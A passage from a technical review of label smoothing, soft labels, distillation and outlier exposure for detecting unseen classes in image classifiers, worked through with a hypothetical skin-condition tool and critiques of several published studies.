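Suppose ε = 0.2 and |α| = 4 for the skin tool. The tool gives one eczema photograph a probability of 0.95 for eczema and 0.05 for psoriasis, so u = −0.9 and ε_i = 0.39. It gives another 0.30 for eczema and 0.60 for psoriasis, so u = 0.3 and ε_i = 0.09. The method therefore pulls the first photograph less firmly towards the other eczema photographs, and the second more firmly. If u or α is 0, ε_i equals the base value of 0.2.

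Because ε_i can approach 2ε in this formula, the base value ε must not exceed 0.5, or some wrong classes could get larger targets than the labelled one. This rules out the value of 0.9 that Vaze and colleagues probably used on Tiny ImageNet. A mislabelled photograph can also look like a confident mistake. If the tool is right and the label is wrong, with u = 0.9, the example gets ε_i = 0.01, and training pushes the classifier towards the wrong class at almost full strength. The formula could therefore work badly on a collection with many labelling errors.

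#### Gains and losses

Bahavan and colleagues added the method to four contrastive recipes that already used fixed smoothing. SpHOR-Lite is SpHOR without mixup. The table shows the change in AUROC in percentage points, with MLS as the score.

| Base method | Birds, far | Birds, near | Aircraft, far | Aircraft, near | Cars, far | Cars, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised contrastive | +0.97 | +0.52 | −0.10 | +1.48 | −0.24 | −0.10 |
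| ConOSR | −0.11 | +0.44 | +0.38 | −0.04 | +0.34 | +0.05 |
| SpHOR-Lite | +0.61 | +0.60 | +0.22 | −0.08 | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| SpHOR | +0.78 | +0.62 | +0.21 | +0.17 | +0.59 | +0.14 |

Eighteen of the 24 changes are gains, and SpHOR improved in every column. But most changes are smaller than the variation between seeds. Even the largest, 1.48 points on near aircraft, is a difference between averages with standard deviations of 1.41 and 1.77.

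The gain of "up to 4.7%" in the abstract is a relative increase, measured on near aircraft with supervised contrastive training and PostMax, a score that divides the top logit by the feature length. The open-set classification rate (OSCR) rose from 64.47% to 67.51%, or 3.04 points, which is well outside the variation between seeds.

On near aircraft, much of per-example smoothing's improvement over fixed smoothing seems to come from avoiding the harm that fixed smoothing does. OSCR with MSP was 68.46% for hard labels, 66.93% for fixed smoothing and 69.26% for per-example smoothing. Per-example smoothing was only 0.8 points above hard labels, about one standard deviation.

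#### Is it the choice of examples or the average?

Per-example smoothing also raises the average smoothing strength. As the observer becomes more confident, most margins move towards −1 and most values of ε_i towards 2ε. In SpHOR on birds, the average rose from 0.3 to 0.524 during training.

To separate the two effects, Bahavan and colleagues smoothed every example in a batch by the batch's average ε_i. In another control, they kept the individual values but reversed their order, so that the clearest examples received the least smoothing. The table shows the gain in OSCR over fixed smoothing, averaged across four scores, three datasets and the four base methods.

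| Training | Gain in OSCR, far | Gain in OSCR, near |
|---|---|---|
| Per-example smoothing | +0.62 | +0.54 |
| Batch average for every example | +0.44 | +0.49 |
| Reversed order | +0.37 | +0.20 |

Using the batch average alone gives about 70% of the gain on far classes and 90% on near ones. The per-example values do better than the average in only 14 of 24 comparisons. Reversing the order of those values reduces the gain further, so which examples receive more smoothing may matter a little. But the rising average explains most of the improvement.

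The base ε may simply have been too low. The controls do not include a constant ε of 0.5, or a plain schedule that raises ε from 0.3 to 0.5 without an observer. Either would be easier to implement than per-example smoothing and would leave one less value to tune, though it would barely reduce computation, since the observer adds only about 0.01% to each training step.

The measured cluster geometry fits the calculation above. Per-example smoothing made clusters more compact in 11 of 12 combinations of method and dataset and moved class means further apart in all 12, even though it usually increased the average smoothing. In the trained encoders, a weaker alignment term therefore accompanied tighter clusters.

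### How the papers picked ε and α

Neither *SpHOR* nor *SmoothOperator* tuned ε for its own loss. Bahavan and colleagues explain that the benchmark of birds, cars and aircraft has no validation set, so they took settings from earlier work to avoid tuning on the test data. *SmoothOperator* takes its values of 0.3 and 0.2 from Vaze and colleagues. Those values come from classifiers trained with ordinary cross-entropy, where ε = 0.3 and 100 classes give an optimal logit gap of 5.46. In the contrastive loss, the same ε sets a target similarity gap of 0.55, and there is no reason to expect one value to be best for both losses.

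Bahavan and colleagues tried seven values of α from 0.5 to 8. They split the training images into folds (three in one part of the paper, four in another) and trained on part of the data. They used images from a different dataset as the unseen classes, with cars for the bird classifier, aircraft for the car classifier and birds for the aircraft classifier. They kept the value with the highest average OSCR under MSP.

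This procedure uses no test classes, but the classes it substitutes for them are much too easy to detect. A car looks nothing like a known bird, while the benchmark's near classes are bird species similar to the known ones. In both papers, smoothing helped with far classes more reliably than with near ones, so tuning on far substitutes is likely to lead to settings that do little for near classes. The chosen values also varied widely. On birds, they were 0.5 for supervised contrastive training and 8 for SpHOR, which could reflect a real difference between the methods or a noisy selection.

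### Picking ε without real unseen classes

The simplest rule is to choose the ε with the best accuracy on held-out images of known classes. This requires no images of unseen classes, but in the sweep by Lee and Cheon, settings with better accuracy and calibration had worse AUROC. In *SpHOR*, smoothing alone lowered accuracy by 0.6 points but raised AUROC on far classes by 3.3, so choosing by accuracy would have meant rejecting a useful setting.

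Known classes left out of training, as in the skin tool comparison, are a better substitute for unseen ones. For each candidate ε, the developer trains the encoder and head on the remaining classes and measures AUROC or OSCR on the left-out ones, which should be done with the same score the finished detector will use. If the detector must catch unseen classes that resemble known ones, the left-out classes should closely resemble some that remain. The developer then trains the final network on all known classes with the chosen ε. Testing it requires unseen classes that played no part in choosing ε, since tuning on the test classes would inflate the result.

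The left-out images must be absent from every stage of training, including any pretraining on similar photographs. If the encoder learned to recognise psoriasis before the experiment, leaving psoriasis out later doesn't test how the tool would handle an unfamiliar rash.

Leaving classes out lowers the number of classes, C, but this has little effect on the optimal logit gap. With ε = 0.1, going from five skin conditions to four reduces the gap from 3.83 to 3.61, whereas doubling ε with five conditions reduces it to 3.04. A value of ε chosen on four conditions should therefore be a reasonable starting point for five.

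Computing time and noise limit how finely a developer can tune ε. Testing values of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, with each of the five conditions left out in turn and three seeds each, requires training 60 encoders. If AUROC varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard error of about 0.8 points. Three runs per setting could detect a gain like the 3.1 points on far aircraft, but reliably detecting a gain of half a point would take more than 60. Testing a few widely spaced values of ε, including 0 (hard labels), is therefore a better use of computing time than testing a fine grid.

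## Choosing soft labels that carry information about the classes

Uniform smoothing gives every wrong class the same target, so a network trained with it tends to lose information about which classes resemble one another. Other soft labels spread the probability unevenly, based on a class hierarchy, several annotators' votes, or another network's outputs.

### Four targets for one photograph

Suppose the skin tool's five conditions are eczema, psoriasis, ringworm, moles and melanoma. Its developers group eczema with psoriasis as inflammatory conditions and moles with melanoma as pigmented ones, and leave ringworm in its own group. Nine of ten dermatologists call one training photograph eczema, and the tenth calls it ringworm. A previously trained network, called a teacher, gives the photograph logits of 4, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1 for the five conditions, in that order.

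| Source of the target | Eczema | Psoriasis | Ringworm | Mole | Melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 0.920 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Hierarchy, β = 5 | 0.907 | 0.074 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Ten annotators | 0.900 | 0 | 0.100 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher | 0.938 | 0.028 | 0.017 | 0.010 | 0.006 |

Eczema gets about the same share in every row, so the targets differ mainly in how they divide the remaining probability. The target from the hierarchy reflects that eczema in general is like psoriasis, while the one from annotators' votes reflects that this particular photograph looks a little like ringworm.

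With uniform or hierarchical soft labels, every eczema photograph has the same target, so a network that fits the targets perfectly gives all of these photographs the same output. Targets from annotators and teachers vary from one photograph to the next, so the network's outputs can also differ within a class.

### From a tree to a label

The hierarchical row comes from a formula that Bertinetto and colleagues proposed in 2020 for classifiers that should make less serious mistakes. For an image of class i, class k gets the target

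exp(−β d(k, i)) / Σ_j exp(−β d(j, i))

Here d, the distance between two classes on the tree, is the height of the lowest node that has both classes beneath it, divided by the height of the whole tree. In a tree with two levels, d is 0 for the class itself, 0.5 for a sibling in the same group and 1 for any other class. With β = 5, the three values of exp(−βd) are 1, 0.082 and 0.0067, and dividing each by the sum over the five conditions gives the row above.

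Because the formula has the form of a softmax, the best logits have a gap of β × d(k, i) between the true class i and class k. This gap is 2.5 for psoriasis and 5 for the other three conditions. Uniform smoothing with ε = 0.1 gives a gap of 3.83 for all four.

A large β makes the label almost hard, while β = 0 gives every class the same target value, so the target no longer shows which class is correct. Increasing β therefore has the opposite effect to increasing ε, which softens the label.

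### Steel defects and a class left out

*Image-based Novel Fault Detection with Deep Learning Classifiers using Hierarchical Labels* (Sergin, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test of these labels on unseen classes. The test used greyscale inspection images from a hot steel rolling mill. Engineers had sorted the defects into 14 classes in eight groups. One group has three classes, four have two and three have one. The paper reports a total of 3,732 images, but its class counts add up to 1,175.

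The researchers chose four classes with different numbers of siblings. They left out one at a time, trained a ResNet-18 on all the other classes, and tested whether it could detect the missing class. The AUROC values are approximate and are for maximum softmax probability (MSP).

| Left-out class | Images | Known siblings | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A12 | 75 | 2 | Above 90% |
| A31 | 115 | 1 | About 80% |
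| A61 | 75 | 1 | About 80% |
| A40 | 18 | 0 | About 70% |

They compared hard and hierarchical labels using three detectors. MSP uses the highest softmax probability as its score. ODIN does the same after dividing the logits by a large constant (1,000 here) and shifting each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the top probability. The Mahalanobis detector uses the distance from an input's features to the nearest class mean, scaled by the spread of the training features.

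#### The hierarchical consistency score

For networks trained on hierarchical labels, Sergin and colleagues also replaced the highest probability in MSP and ODIN with a new score. If ŷ is the predicted class, l_k(ŷ) its hierarchical label and p_k the network's output, the score is

−Σ_k l_k(ŷ) log p_k

This is the cross-entropy between the output and the training label for the predicted class. It is lowest when the two match, and a high value marks the input as coming from an unseen class. The values below are for the skin tool at β = 5, and the predicted class is eczema in every case.

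| Eczema | Psoriasis | Ringworm | Mole and melanoma, each | MSP | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.907 | 0.074 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| 0.50 | 0.017 | 0.45 | 0.017 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 0.999 | 0.00025 | 0.00025 | 0.00025 | 0.999 | 0.77 |

MSP cannot separate the second and third rows, but the consistency score rates the third as less familiar because the runner-up, ringworm, belongs to another group. The last row shows a drawback of the consistency score, since an extremely confident output also counts as unfamiliar. A textbook photograph of eczema could get such an output if the network overshoots its target.

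The score depends on the network's outputs for known defects following the tree. Sergin and colleagues checked this by ranking the classes by probability and measuring each class's distance on the tree from the predicted class. After training with hierarchical labels, this distance rose steadily as the classes became less probable for known defects, but not for left-out defects. With hard labels, it did not rise steadily even for known defects.

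#### Gains in all four cases

With MSP, hierarchical labels and the consistency score raised both the median and the best AUROC for all four left-out classes. ODIN improved similarly. In both cases the labels and the score changed together, so either could have caused the gain. Only the Mahalanobis comparison kept the score the same, which isolates the effect of the labels, and hierarchical labels improved its results too.

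The values of β make it hard to attribute these gains to the tree. The main comparison includes runs with β = 10 and β = 100. At β = 10, a class with one known sibling keeps 99.3% of the target probability, so the label is about as soft as uniform smoothing with ε = 0.008. At β = 100, a sibling's target is exp(−50), or about 2 × 10⁻²², so the label is effectively hard and the consistency score ranks inputs exactly as MSP does. A network trained with β = 100 should therefore perform like the baseline, apart from random variation between runs.

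Sergin and colleagues nevertheless found that both values worked fairly well for MSP and ODIN, except on A12, and that the Mahalanobis score performed about equally well at β = 1, 10 and 100. They recommend 10 as the most stable choice. If nearly hard labels do as well as softer ones, some of the reported advantage over hard labels may come from differences between training runs. They also did not train a network with uniform smoothing, so their results don't show whether the tree matters or only the softness of the labels.

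### When a shared branch should help

There is still a good argument that a tree should help with an unseen class whose relatives are known. Hierarchical labels encourage the encoder to learn features shared by a whole group. A new inflammatory rash would have the group's features but not the distinguishing marks of eczema or psoriasis, so the network should split the probability between them. That lowers MSP, as in the second row of the table of scores.

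The labels should help most when a new condition belongs to a known group. If it belongs to none, as with a burn, the labels contain no information about where its features should go. The consistency score can still help there because it penalises outputs that cross group boundaries, and the classifier might split a burn between eczema and ringworm, as in the third row.

Shared branches can also make unseen classes harder to detect. Hierarchical labels draw sibling classes together in feature space, as plots of the steel features show, so an unseen class could fall inside the cluster of a known sibling.

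The steel results are inconclusive. If this argument is right, A12 should gain most from hierarchical labels and A40 least, yet Sergin and colleagues report gains for both. The A40 gain is weak evidence because the test set has only 18 A40 images. At an AUROC of 70%, the standard error is roughly 5 to 7 points, although comparing two networks on the same images cancels some of the noise.

The tree was also a poor guide to how hard a class was to detect. A12 was the easiest despite having two known siblings, because it is a dark version of a defect whose known forms are pale. A developer should check that the groups reflect how the images look, since a medical taxonomy based on causes, for example, may place two similar-looking rashes far apart.

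When the classes have no tree, their similarities can be estimated from the network's outputs. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *COLAM*, train for several epochs on hard labels, average the outputs for all training images of a class, turn the average into that class's soft label, and repeat. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained this way reached 77.56% accuracy, compared with 76.69% with uniform smoothing and 76.58% with hard labels. They report only accuracy, so the effect on detecting unseen classes is unknown.

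### Labels from people who disagree

*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) introduced CIFAR-10H, the best-known collection of human label distributions. For this dataset, 2,571 people classified images from the CIFAR-10 test set by clicking one of the ten class names, which gave about 51 judgments for each of the 10,000 images. Each image's soft label is the share of votes that each class received.

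Peterson and colleagues trained eight network designs on these human labels and on hard labels. The human labels raised average accuracy on other CIFAR-10 images from 83.5% to 84.5%. They also made the networks much less confident when wrong and only slightly less confident when right, which should help selective classification.

The gain grew to two points, from 49.4% to 51.4%, on a collection of less typical images. This test rewards assigning unusual images to known classes, which is the opposite of detecting unseen ones. The correct answer for its zebras, for example, is "horse", but a detector that treats zebras as a new class should reject them. Better generalisation to unusual examples of a class could even make a classifier more likely to accept images from a neighbouring class.

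#### A test without the needed baseline

In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) trained ResNet-18 networks on 8,000 CIFAR-10H images and tested them on images from unseen classes. They compared two ways of using the votes. One used the ordinary soft label, and the other drew one vote per image at random in each pass through the data and treated it as a hard label. Both methods give the same average gradient, because the sampled one-hot labels average to the soft label, but sampling adds noise where people disagree.

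| AUROC | Soft labels | Sampled votes |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers, MSP | 83.6% | 85.2% |
| House numbers, energy | 86.3% | 87.9% |
| House numbers, KNN | 79.7% | 77.4% |
| CIFAR-100, MSP | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| CIFAR-100, energy | 81.0% | 81.9% |
| CIFAR-100, KNN | 80.1% | 80.3% |

Sampling helped slightly with the logit scores but lowered the nearest-neighbour score (KNN) on house numbers. The results for house numbers also compare ten runs with five, and the differences are smaller than the variation between runs. Both columns use the annotators' votes, and neither is compared with a network trained on the majority vote. It is therefore still a conjecture that networks trained on human soft labels detect unseen classes better than those trained on hard labels.

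The same study did include majority-vote and smoothed networks in its tests on known classes. There, the expected calibration error was 1.9% with human soft labels, 6.0% with uniform smoothing and 7.0% with the majority vote. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh also measured how well a network's uncertainty tracked human disagreement from image to image. Smoothing made the network less confident, but worse at identifying ambiguous images. The rank correlation between uncertainty and disagreement was 0.39 with human labels, 0.29 with the majority vote and 0.21 with uniform smoothing.

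This gives some reason to expect an advantage on near unseen classes. A network that has learned to divide its probability between classes on ambiguous images might do the same for an unfamiliar rash that resembles two known ones. But the votes only describe confusion among known classes. The CIFAR-10H participants could not answer "none of these", so their labels contain no direct evidence about what an unfamiliar image looks like.

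The other difficulty is the cost of collecting votes. Most collections have far fewer than 51 votes per image, and a distribution estimated from three dermatologists is coarse. When Gheibi and Ghazizadeh kept only five simulated votes per image, sampled votes predicted the full human distribution better than soft labels did, although five runs provide only weak evidence. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) describes another remedy, asking each person for probabilities instead of a single choice. In that study, this improved generalisation and calibration with fewer annotators.

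### Labels from a teacher

In distillation, a student network learns from the outputs of a teacher. The loss is

(1 − ε) · CE(one-hot, student) + ε · CE(teacher, student)

where CE is cross-entropy. Replacing the teacher's output with a uniform distribution gives ordinary label smoothing. Developers often divide both networks' logits by a temperature T before comparing them. At T = 4, the teacher's target for the eczema photograph changes from 0.94 to 0.42 for eczema, and the other conditions get between 0.12 and 0.17. A higher temperature makes the teacher's ranking of the wrong classes count for more in the loss.

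#### A student that never saw an outlier

Lee and Cheon used distillation to pass on a teacher's ability to detect unfamiliar images. They fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 teacher with outlier exposure, using Tiny ImageNet as the outliers, then trained two students on CIFAR-10 images alone with the teacher's soft labels. One student had the teacher's design, a wide residual network, and the other was a DenseNet with half as many weights.

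| Unfamiliar images (AUROC) | Teacher | Student, same design | Student, DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 84.28% | 90.95% | 93.30% |
| Clothing | 95.16% | 96.03% | 96.61% |
| House numbers | 94.19% | 94.50% | 94.19% |
| Scenes | 99.99% | 99.94% | 99.94% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 99.99% | 99.78% | 99.83% |

The students matched the teacher on four collections and beat it on handwritten digits. The teacher had trained on Tiny ImageNet, so the last row doesn't test it on new outliers, but the students had seen no outliers. Outlier exposure had lowered the teacher's accuracy from 95.12% to 94.74%, but the student reached 95.10%.

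The experiment proves that helpful soft labels exist, because a network trained only on images of known classes, each paired with a soft label, became good at detecting unseen classes. The DenseNet result makes it unlikely that these labels work for only one architecture.

Lee and Cheon's targets came from a teacher that had seen outliers, and nobody could have derived them from the class names alone. Outlier exposure probably changed the teacher's outputs on known images too, perhaps by flattening them for images that share textures with the outliers, and the student would learn these changes through its labels. Lee and Cheon did not identify which features of the targets mattered or give a rule for computing them without such a teacher.

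A developer who has suitable outliers could train on them directly. The two-step route makes more sense when the final network must be small, or when one organisation holds outlier images it cannot share. All five collections are entirely or mostly far from CIFAR-10's classes, so they don't test detection of unseen classes close to those.

### What else a student inherits

Soft labels from an ordinary teacher may be less useful. In *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers*, Abbasi (2026) studied classifiers that identify web services from encrypted network traffic. The data cover one year and 102 known services. The unseen services were either "far", from categories missing in training, or "near", from categories that included known services.

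Students can resemble their teachers because all soft labels regularise a network. To separate this effect from that of the information in the labels, Abbasi trained identical small students from two teachers of equal accuracy, one an ensemble of five networks and the other a single wide network. Neither teacher had trained on outliers. He fixed the design and hypotheses before computing any test results but posted the public registration only afterwards.

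A student's scores shifted towards those of its own teacher at a temperature of T = 4 but not at T = 1, which gave the best accuracy. At T = 1, the targets from a teacher with 96% accuracy are almost one-hot and contain little information specific to that teacher. Choosing the temperature by accuracy can therefore remove the information that the developer wanted the student to learn from the teacher.

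At T = 4, the student also inherited its teacher's poorer detection of near unseen services. With MSP and energy scores, distillation detected unseen services no better than ordinary training and worse than uniform smoothing with ε = 0.05, though its calibration was better.

In an exploratory analysis added after the main results, a score computed from features gave the teacher an AUROC 7.3 points higher than that of a student trained on hard labels, whereas the energy score had shown no difference. The T = 4 student gained most of this advantage, but a student trained with uniform smoothing and no teacher gained more than the T = 4 student. These results come from network traffic and a very small student, so the effect sizes may not carry over to images. Still, any claim that a teacher has passed on its ability to detect unseen classes needs uniform smoothing as a baseline.

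Overconfidence passed from teacher to student more readily. Abbasi trained one teacher with a planted shortcut, a feature that predicted the service in training but was unreliable later. A student that never received this feature still became overconfident. Contrary to his prediction, its detection of unseen services improved slightly, so overconfidence alone did not indicate a worse detector.

Results in *When Data-Free Knowledge Distillation Meets Non-Transferable Teacher* (2025) suggest that a student does not inherit a teacher's flaw if the flaw does not affect the teacher's outputs on the student's training images. The paper tested teachers deliberately trained to fail on images from a second source. One teacher had an accuracy of 10.4% on that source. A student that learned from its outputs on CIFAR-10 alone reached 58.1% on the second source, but a student that also learned from its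 outputs on the second source reached only 10.5%. These figures measure classification of known classes, not detection of unseen ones.

The choice of training images matters, as does the choice of teacher. If the student trains on blended images, the teacher has to label inputs unlike its own training data. According to *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026), earlier research had not directly addressed whether a teacher's predictions remain reliable on such inputs.

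#### Teachers trained with smoothing

A teacher that perfectly fits uniform smoothed labels gives the student no information beyond those labels. For the skin tool at ε = 0.1, it would assign every eczema photograph 0.92 for eczema and 0.02 for each other condition, the same target the student would get from label smoothing alone. If the teacher's logits for the wrong classes are equal, changing the temperature cannot recover differences between those classes.

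Real teachers fit their labels imperfectly, so some differences remain. *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility* (2022) found that, at higher temperatures, the features learned by students of smoothed teachers drift towards similar classes. The features of eczema photographs, for example, would move towards those of psoriasis. This drift reduces the separation that smoothing had created between similar classes. It might also leave less room for an unseen class between them, though the study did not measure detection. A teacher trained on hard labels is therefore a better starting point for a developer who needs a high temperature to pass on the ability to detect unseen classes.

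### Separating information from softness

An informative label differs from a hard one in two ways, because it is softer and because it ranks the wrong classes. Most of the studies above change both at once. A developer can separate them by training four networks, with:

- hard labels
- uniform smoothing, with ε set so that the labelled class keeps the same average share as in the informative labels
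- the informative labels
- the informative labels with the shares of the wrong classes shuffled within each target

If shuffled labels work as well as the real ones, the class information in the real labels is not responsible for the gain. For a hierarchy, the equivalent control is a tree of the same shape with the classes placed at random.

When a developer holds out a known class to stand in for an unseen one, the source of the soft labels must exclude that class too. If the held-out class is psoriasis, a teacher model trained on it has learned to distinguish it from eczema, and the teacher's outputs on eczema photographs can pass that information to the classifier. The developer should therefore train the teacher without psoriasis, drop any annotator votes for it and rescale the rest, and rebuild any class tree without it.

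For the skin tool, the easiest informative labels to try are those based on a class hierarchy, since they need no new annotations and no second network. A β of about 5 makes these labels soft enough to differ from hard ones, unlike the larger values in the steel study. If several dermatologists have already labelled each photograph, better calibration alone would be reason enough to use their votes as soft labels. Comparing these labels with the alternatives would also provide the missing test on unseen conditions.

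## Giving soft labels to outliers and to mixed images

A developer can keep hard labels for images from the known classes and give soft labels to other images that the classifier should treat as unfamiliar. These can be outliers, which are real images from outside the known classes, or blends of two images from the known classes. These methods set a target output for some unfamiliar inputs, whereas ordinary training leaves the network's output on such inputs unconstrained.

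### A uniform label for outliers

Outlier exposure adds to the ordinary loss λ times the cross-entropy between a uniform target and the network's output on an outlier. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) proposed the method and set λ to 0.5 for images. If the skin tool were trained with a photograph of a burn as an outlier, the photograph's target would be 0.2 for each of the five conditions.

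The gradient on logit k is λ(p_k − 1/C) for an outlier and p_k minus the smoothed label for a smoothed known example. Suppose a photograph produces the logits used earlier (4, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1), which give the first condition a probability of 0.938. The gradient on the top logit depends on how training uses the photograph.

| Use in training | Gradient on the top logit |
|---|---|
| Example of the first condition, hard label | −0.062 |
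| Example of the first condition, smoothed label (ε = 0.1) | +0.018 |
| Outlier, uniform label (λ = 0.5) | +0.369 |

A positive gradient lowers the logit. The gradient on the outlier is about 20 times as large as the one on the smoothed example, and it acts on an image that should score low. Smoothing affects unseen images only through the shared weights, whereas outlier exposure lowers the score of the burn directly. Hard labels continue to raise the scores of the known conditions.

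The outlier's gradient reaches zero when all five logits are equal. Outlier gradients, like those for known examples, sum to zero over the classes, so the average logit should stay near zero. Equal logits would then all be near zero, and the maximum logit score (MLS) should fall along with the maximum softmax probability (MSP). If the average could drift, the logits could all equal 10, and MLS would be high.

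Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned trained classifiers with this loss, usually for ten passes through the data. The outliers for the first three datasets below were small photographs from the web. For the other two, they were ImageNet images from outside the standard 1,000 classes. The scores are MSP's AUROC, averaged over several kinds of unfamiliar image, none of which were used as outliers in training.

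| Known classes | Before | After outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Scenes | 66.5% | 90.6% |

These gains are much larger than any that label smoothing produced in a modern network, but many of the test images were very different from the known classes, and some were only random noise or coloured blobs.

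### The entropic open-set loss

Dhamija and colleagues gave outliers the same uniform label in their entropic open-set loss, also published in 2018. For a known example, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the labelled class, and for an outlier it is −(1/C) Σ_k log p_k, so each outlier has the same weight as a known example. They trained with outliers from the start and drew them from a few chosen classes instead of a broad collection.

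They also examined how the loss affects the features. If the head has no bias terms, a feature vector of length zero makes every logit zero and so minimises the loss for an outlier. Other vectors can do the same if they lie in directions that affect no logit, but in practice the features shrank. In the small digit classifier mentioned earlier, the entropic loss cut the average feature length of unseen inputs from 34% to 3% of the average for known inputs. This difference in length can help MLS, but it does not affect the nearest-neighbour score (KNN).

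#### The ImageNet evaluation

*Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* tested the loss on ResNet-50 networks, using three ways of dividing ImageNet classes:

- **Far:** the known classes are dog breeds, the outliers are other four-legged animals, and the unseen classes include vehicles, devices and food.
- **Intermediate:** the known classes and outliers are different hunting dogs, and the unseen classes are other four-legged animals.
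- **Near:** the known, outlier and unseen classes all come from the same groups.

The evaluation measured detection on new images from the outlier classes and on classes absent from training. The table gives AUROC for ordinary training, which used no outliers, and for training with the entropic loss.

| Division | Score | Outlier classes, ordinary | Outlier classes, entropic | Unseen classes, ordinary | Unseen classes, entropic |
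|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far | MSP | 78.1% | 99.3% | 88.1% | 96.6% |
| Far | MLS | 86.0% | 99.6% | 96.9% | 97.9% |
| Intermediate | MSP | 70.2% | 91.8% | 77.3% | 81.8% |
| Intermediate | MLS | 73.2% | 92.4% | 85.2% | 82.9% |
| Near | MSP | 73.6% | 91.2% | 80.1% | 83.4% |
| Near | MLS | 72.0% | 91.5% | 83.6% | 83.4% |

The loss raised AUROC by 14 to 22 points on the outlier classes. On unseen classes, it raised AUROC by 3 to 9 points with MSP, but with MLS it raised AUROC by only one point in the far division and lowered it in the other two. In the intermediate division, an ordinary network with MLS detected unseen classes better than any of the 14 other combinations of training method and score. A developer who already used MLS could therefore have collected outliers, trained on them, and ended up with a worse detector.

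The result also depends on the measure. In the near division, AUROC with MLS fell slightly, but at a false-positive rate of 10%, the share of known images that were accepted as known and correctly classified rose from 51.9% to 55.8%.

Accuracy on known classes rose from 67.8% to 68.4% in the far division, but fell from 68.3% to 66.4% in the intermediate one and from 77.7% to 76.3% in the near one. The evaluation's explanation for these losses is that the known and outlier classes are similar, together with the full weight on every outlier.

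A developer could instead put all outliers in one extra class. According to the evaluation, this worked less well than the entropic loss throughout, but its results include exceptions. In the near division with MLS, for example, the extra class reached an AUROC of 84.9% on unseen classes, compared with 83.4% for the entropic loss.

### Choosing the outliers and their weight

Training a classifier on outliers close to the known classes can also help it reject distant inputs, but distant outliers may not help it reject close ones. When Dhamija and colleagues used handwritten letters as outliers for a digit classifier, it also became better at rejecting CIFAR photographs. Using CIFAR photographs as outliers did not help it reject letters. The network can tell a photograph from a digit without learning anything about the shapes of digits.

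Close outliers also help with only some unseen classes. Training a CIFAR-10 classifier with half of the CIFAR-100 class groups as outliers improved its results when the other half were the unseen classes. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the share of known images it accepted and classified correctly rose from 23.4% to 35.0%. That share fell from 46.0% to 42.8% when the unseen images were house numbers.

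More varied outliers also improve detection. Hendrycks and colleagues found that a CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved when its only outliers were the ten classes of CIFAR-10. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers from CIFAR-100, the area under the precision-recall curve, another summary of detection, rose from 78.5% with ten outlier classes to 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50. The number of images mattered less, and 50,000 web photographs worked almost as well as the much larger collection.

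Artificial outliers work much less well than real ones. When the researchers used known images with added noise as outliers, the network memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else. Images from a generative network worked slightly better, raising AUROC for CIFAR-10 from 88.1% to 89.6%, but fine-tuning with real photographs raised it to 97.2%.

For the skin tool, these results suggest using outlier photographs of many other skin conditions, with some of healthy skin and unrelated objects. Its developers should check these photographs for the five known conditions, because a uniform label on an eczema photograph would train the tool to be less confident in identifying eczema. They should also keep some of the other conditions out of training and test on those, because the tool may perform much better on the outlier classes it was trained on than on new ones.

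Hendrycks and colleagues set λ to 0.5 so that it had a negligible effect on accuracy. The skin tool's developers could start with the same value and reduce it if accuracy on the known conditions drops.

### Outlier labels that keep some resemblance

A burn may look more like eczema than like a mole, but a uniform label gives both classes the same probability. Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AOE* that uniform labels shrink the differences between an outlier's logits too much. If each training step moves the logits by η times the gradient, it changes the difference between logits i and j by −η(p_i − p_j), so the larger logit always moves towards the smaller one.

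AOE replaces the uniform label with a softened copy of the network's prediction, softmax(z/T), where z is the outlier's logits and T is a temperature of at least 1. For five conditions with logits 4, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1, T = 2 gives the label 0.67, 0.12, 0.09, 0.07 and 0.05. A training step with this label narrows the gap between the top two logits about 40% as much as a step with the uniform label would.

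The method learns T during training from the sum of two terms:

D(softmax(z/T), uniform) + D(softmax(z), softmax(z/T))

D measures the difference between two distributions. A high T reduces the first term, while T = 1 makes the second zero. The joint version of AOE trains the network and T together to minimise this sum plus the ordinary loss on known examples. An alternating version updates T using only the first term, then holds it fixed while the network learns from the softened labels. Neither version uses T after training.

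#### What the theory supports

Wan and colleagues define separation as the average score of known inputs minus that of outliers, and derive an upper bound on it for MSP. They interpret the bound to mean that too much contraction reduces separation. But an outlier with uniform probabilities has an MSP of 1/C, the lowest possible value, so complete contraction gives the largest possible separation if the known scores stay the same. The bound is consistent with this, because both of its main terms for outliers are least harmful when the gap between their top two logits is zero.

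The softened label doesn't change the end point either. If T stays above 1, an outlier's prediction matches its own softened copy only when both are uniform. The label slows the prediction's movement toward uniform, and training may finish before it gets there.

Any advantage must therefore come from effects on other images. To make a burn's probabilities equal, the encoder may have to suppress features that it also needs for recognising eczema. A weaker push toward equal probabilities could preserve more of these features, which would help with examples of known classes and perhaps with unseen classes that differ from the outliers. The paper's bound does not cover these effects, so the case for AOE depends on the paper's experiments.

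#### Gains that depend on the network

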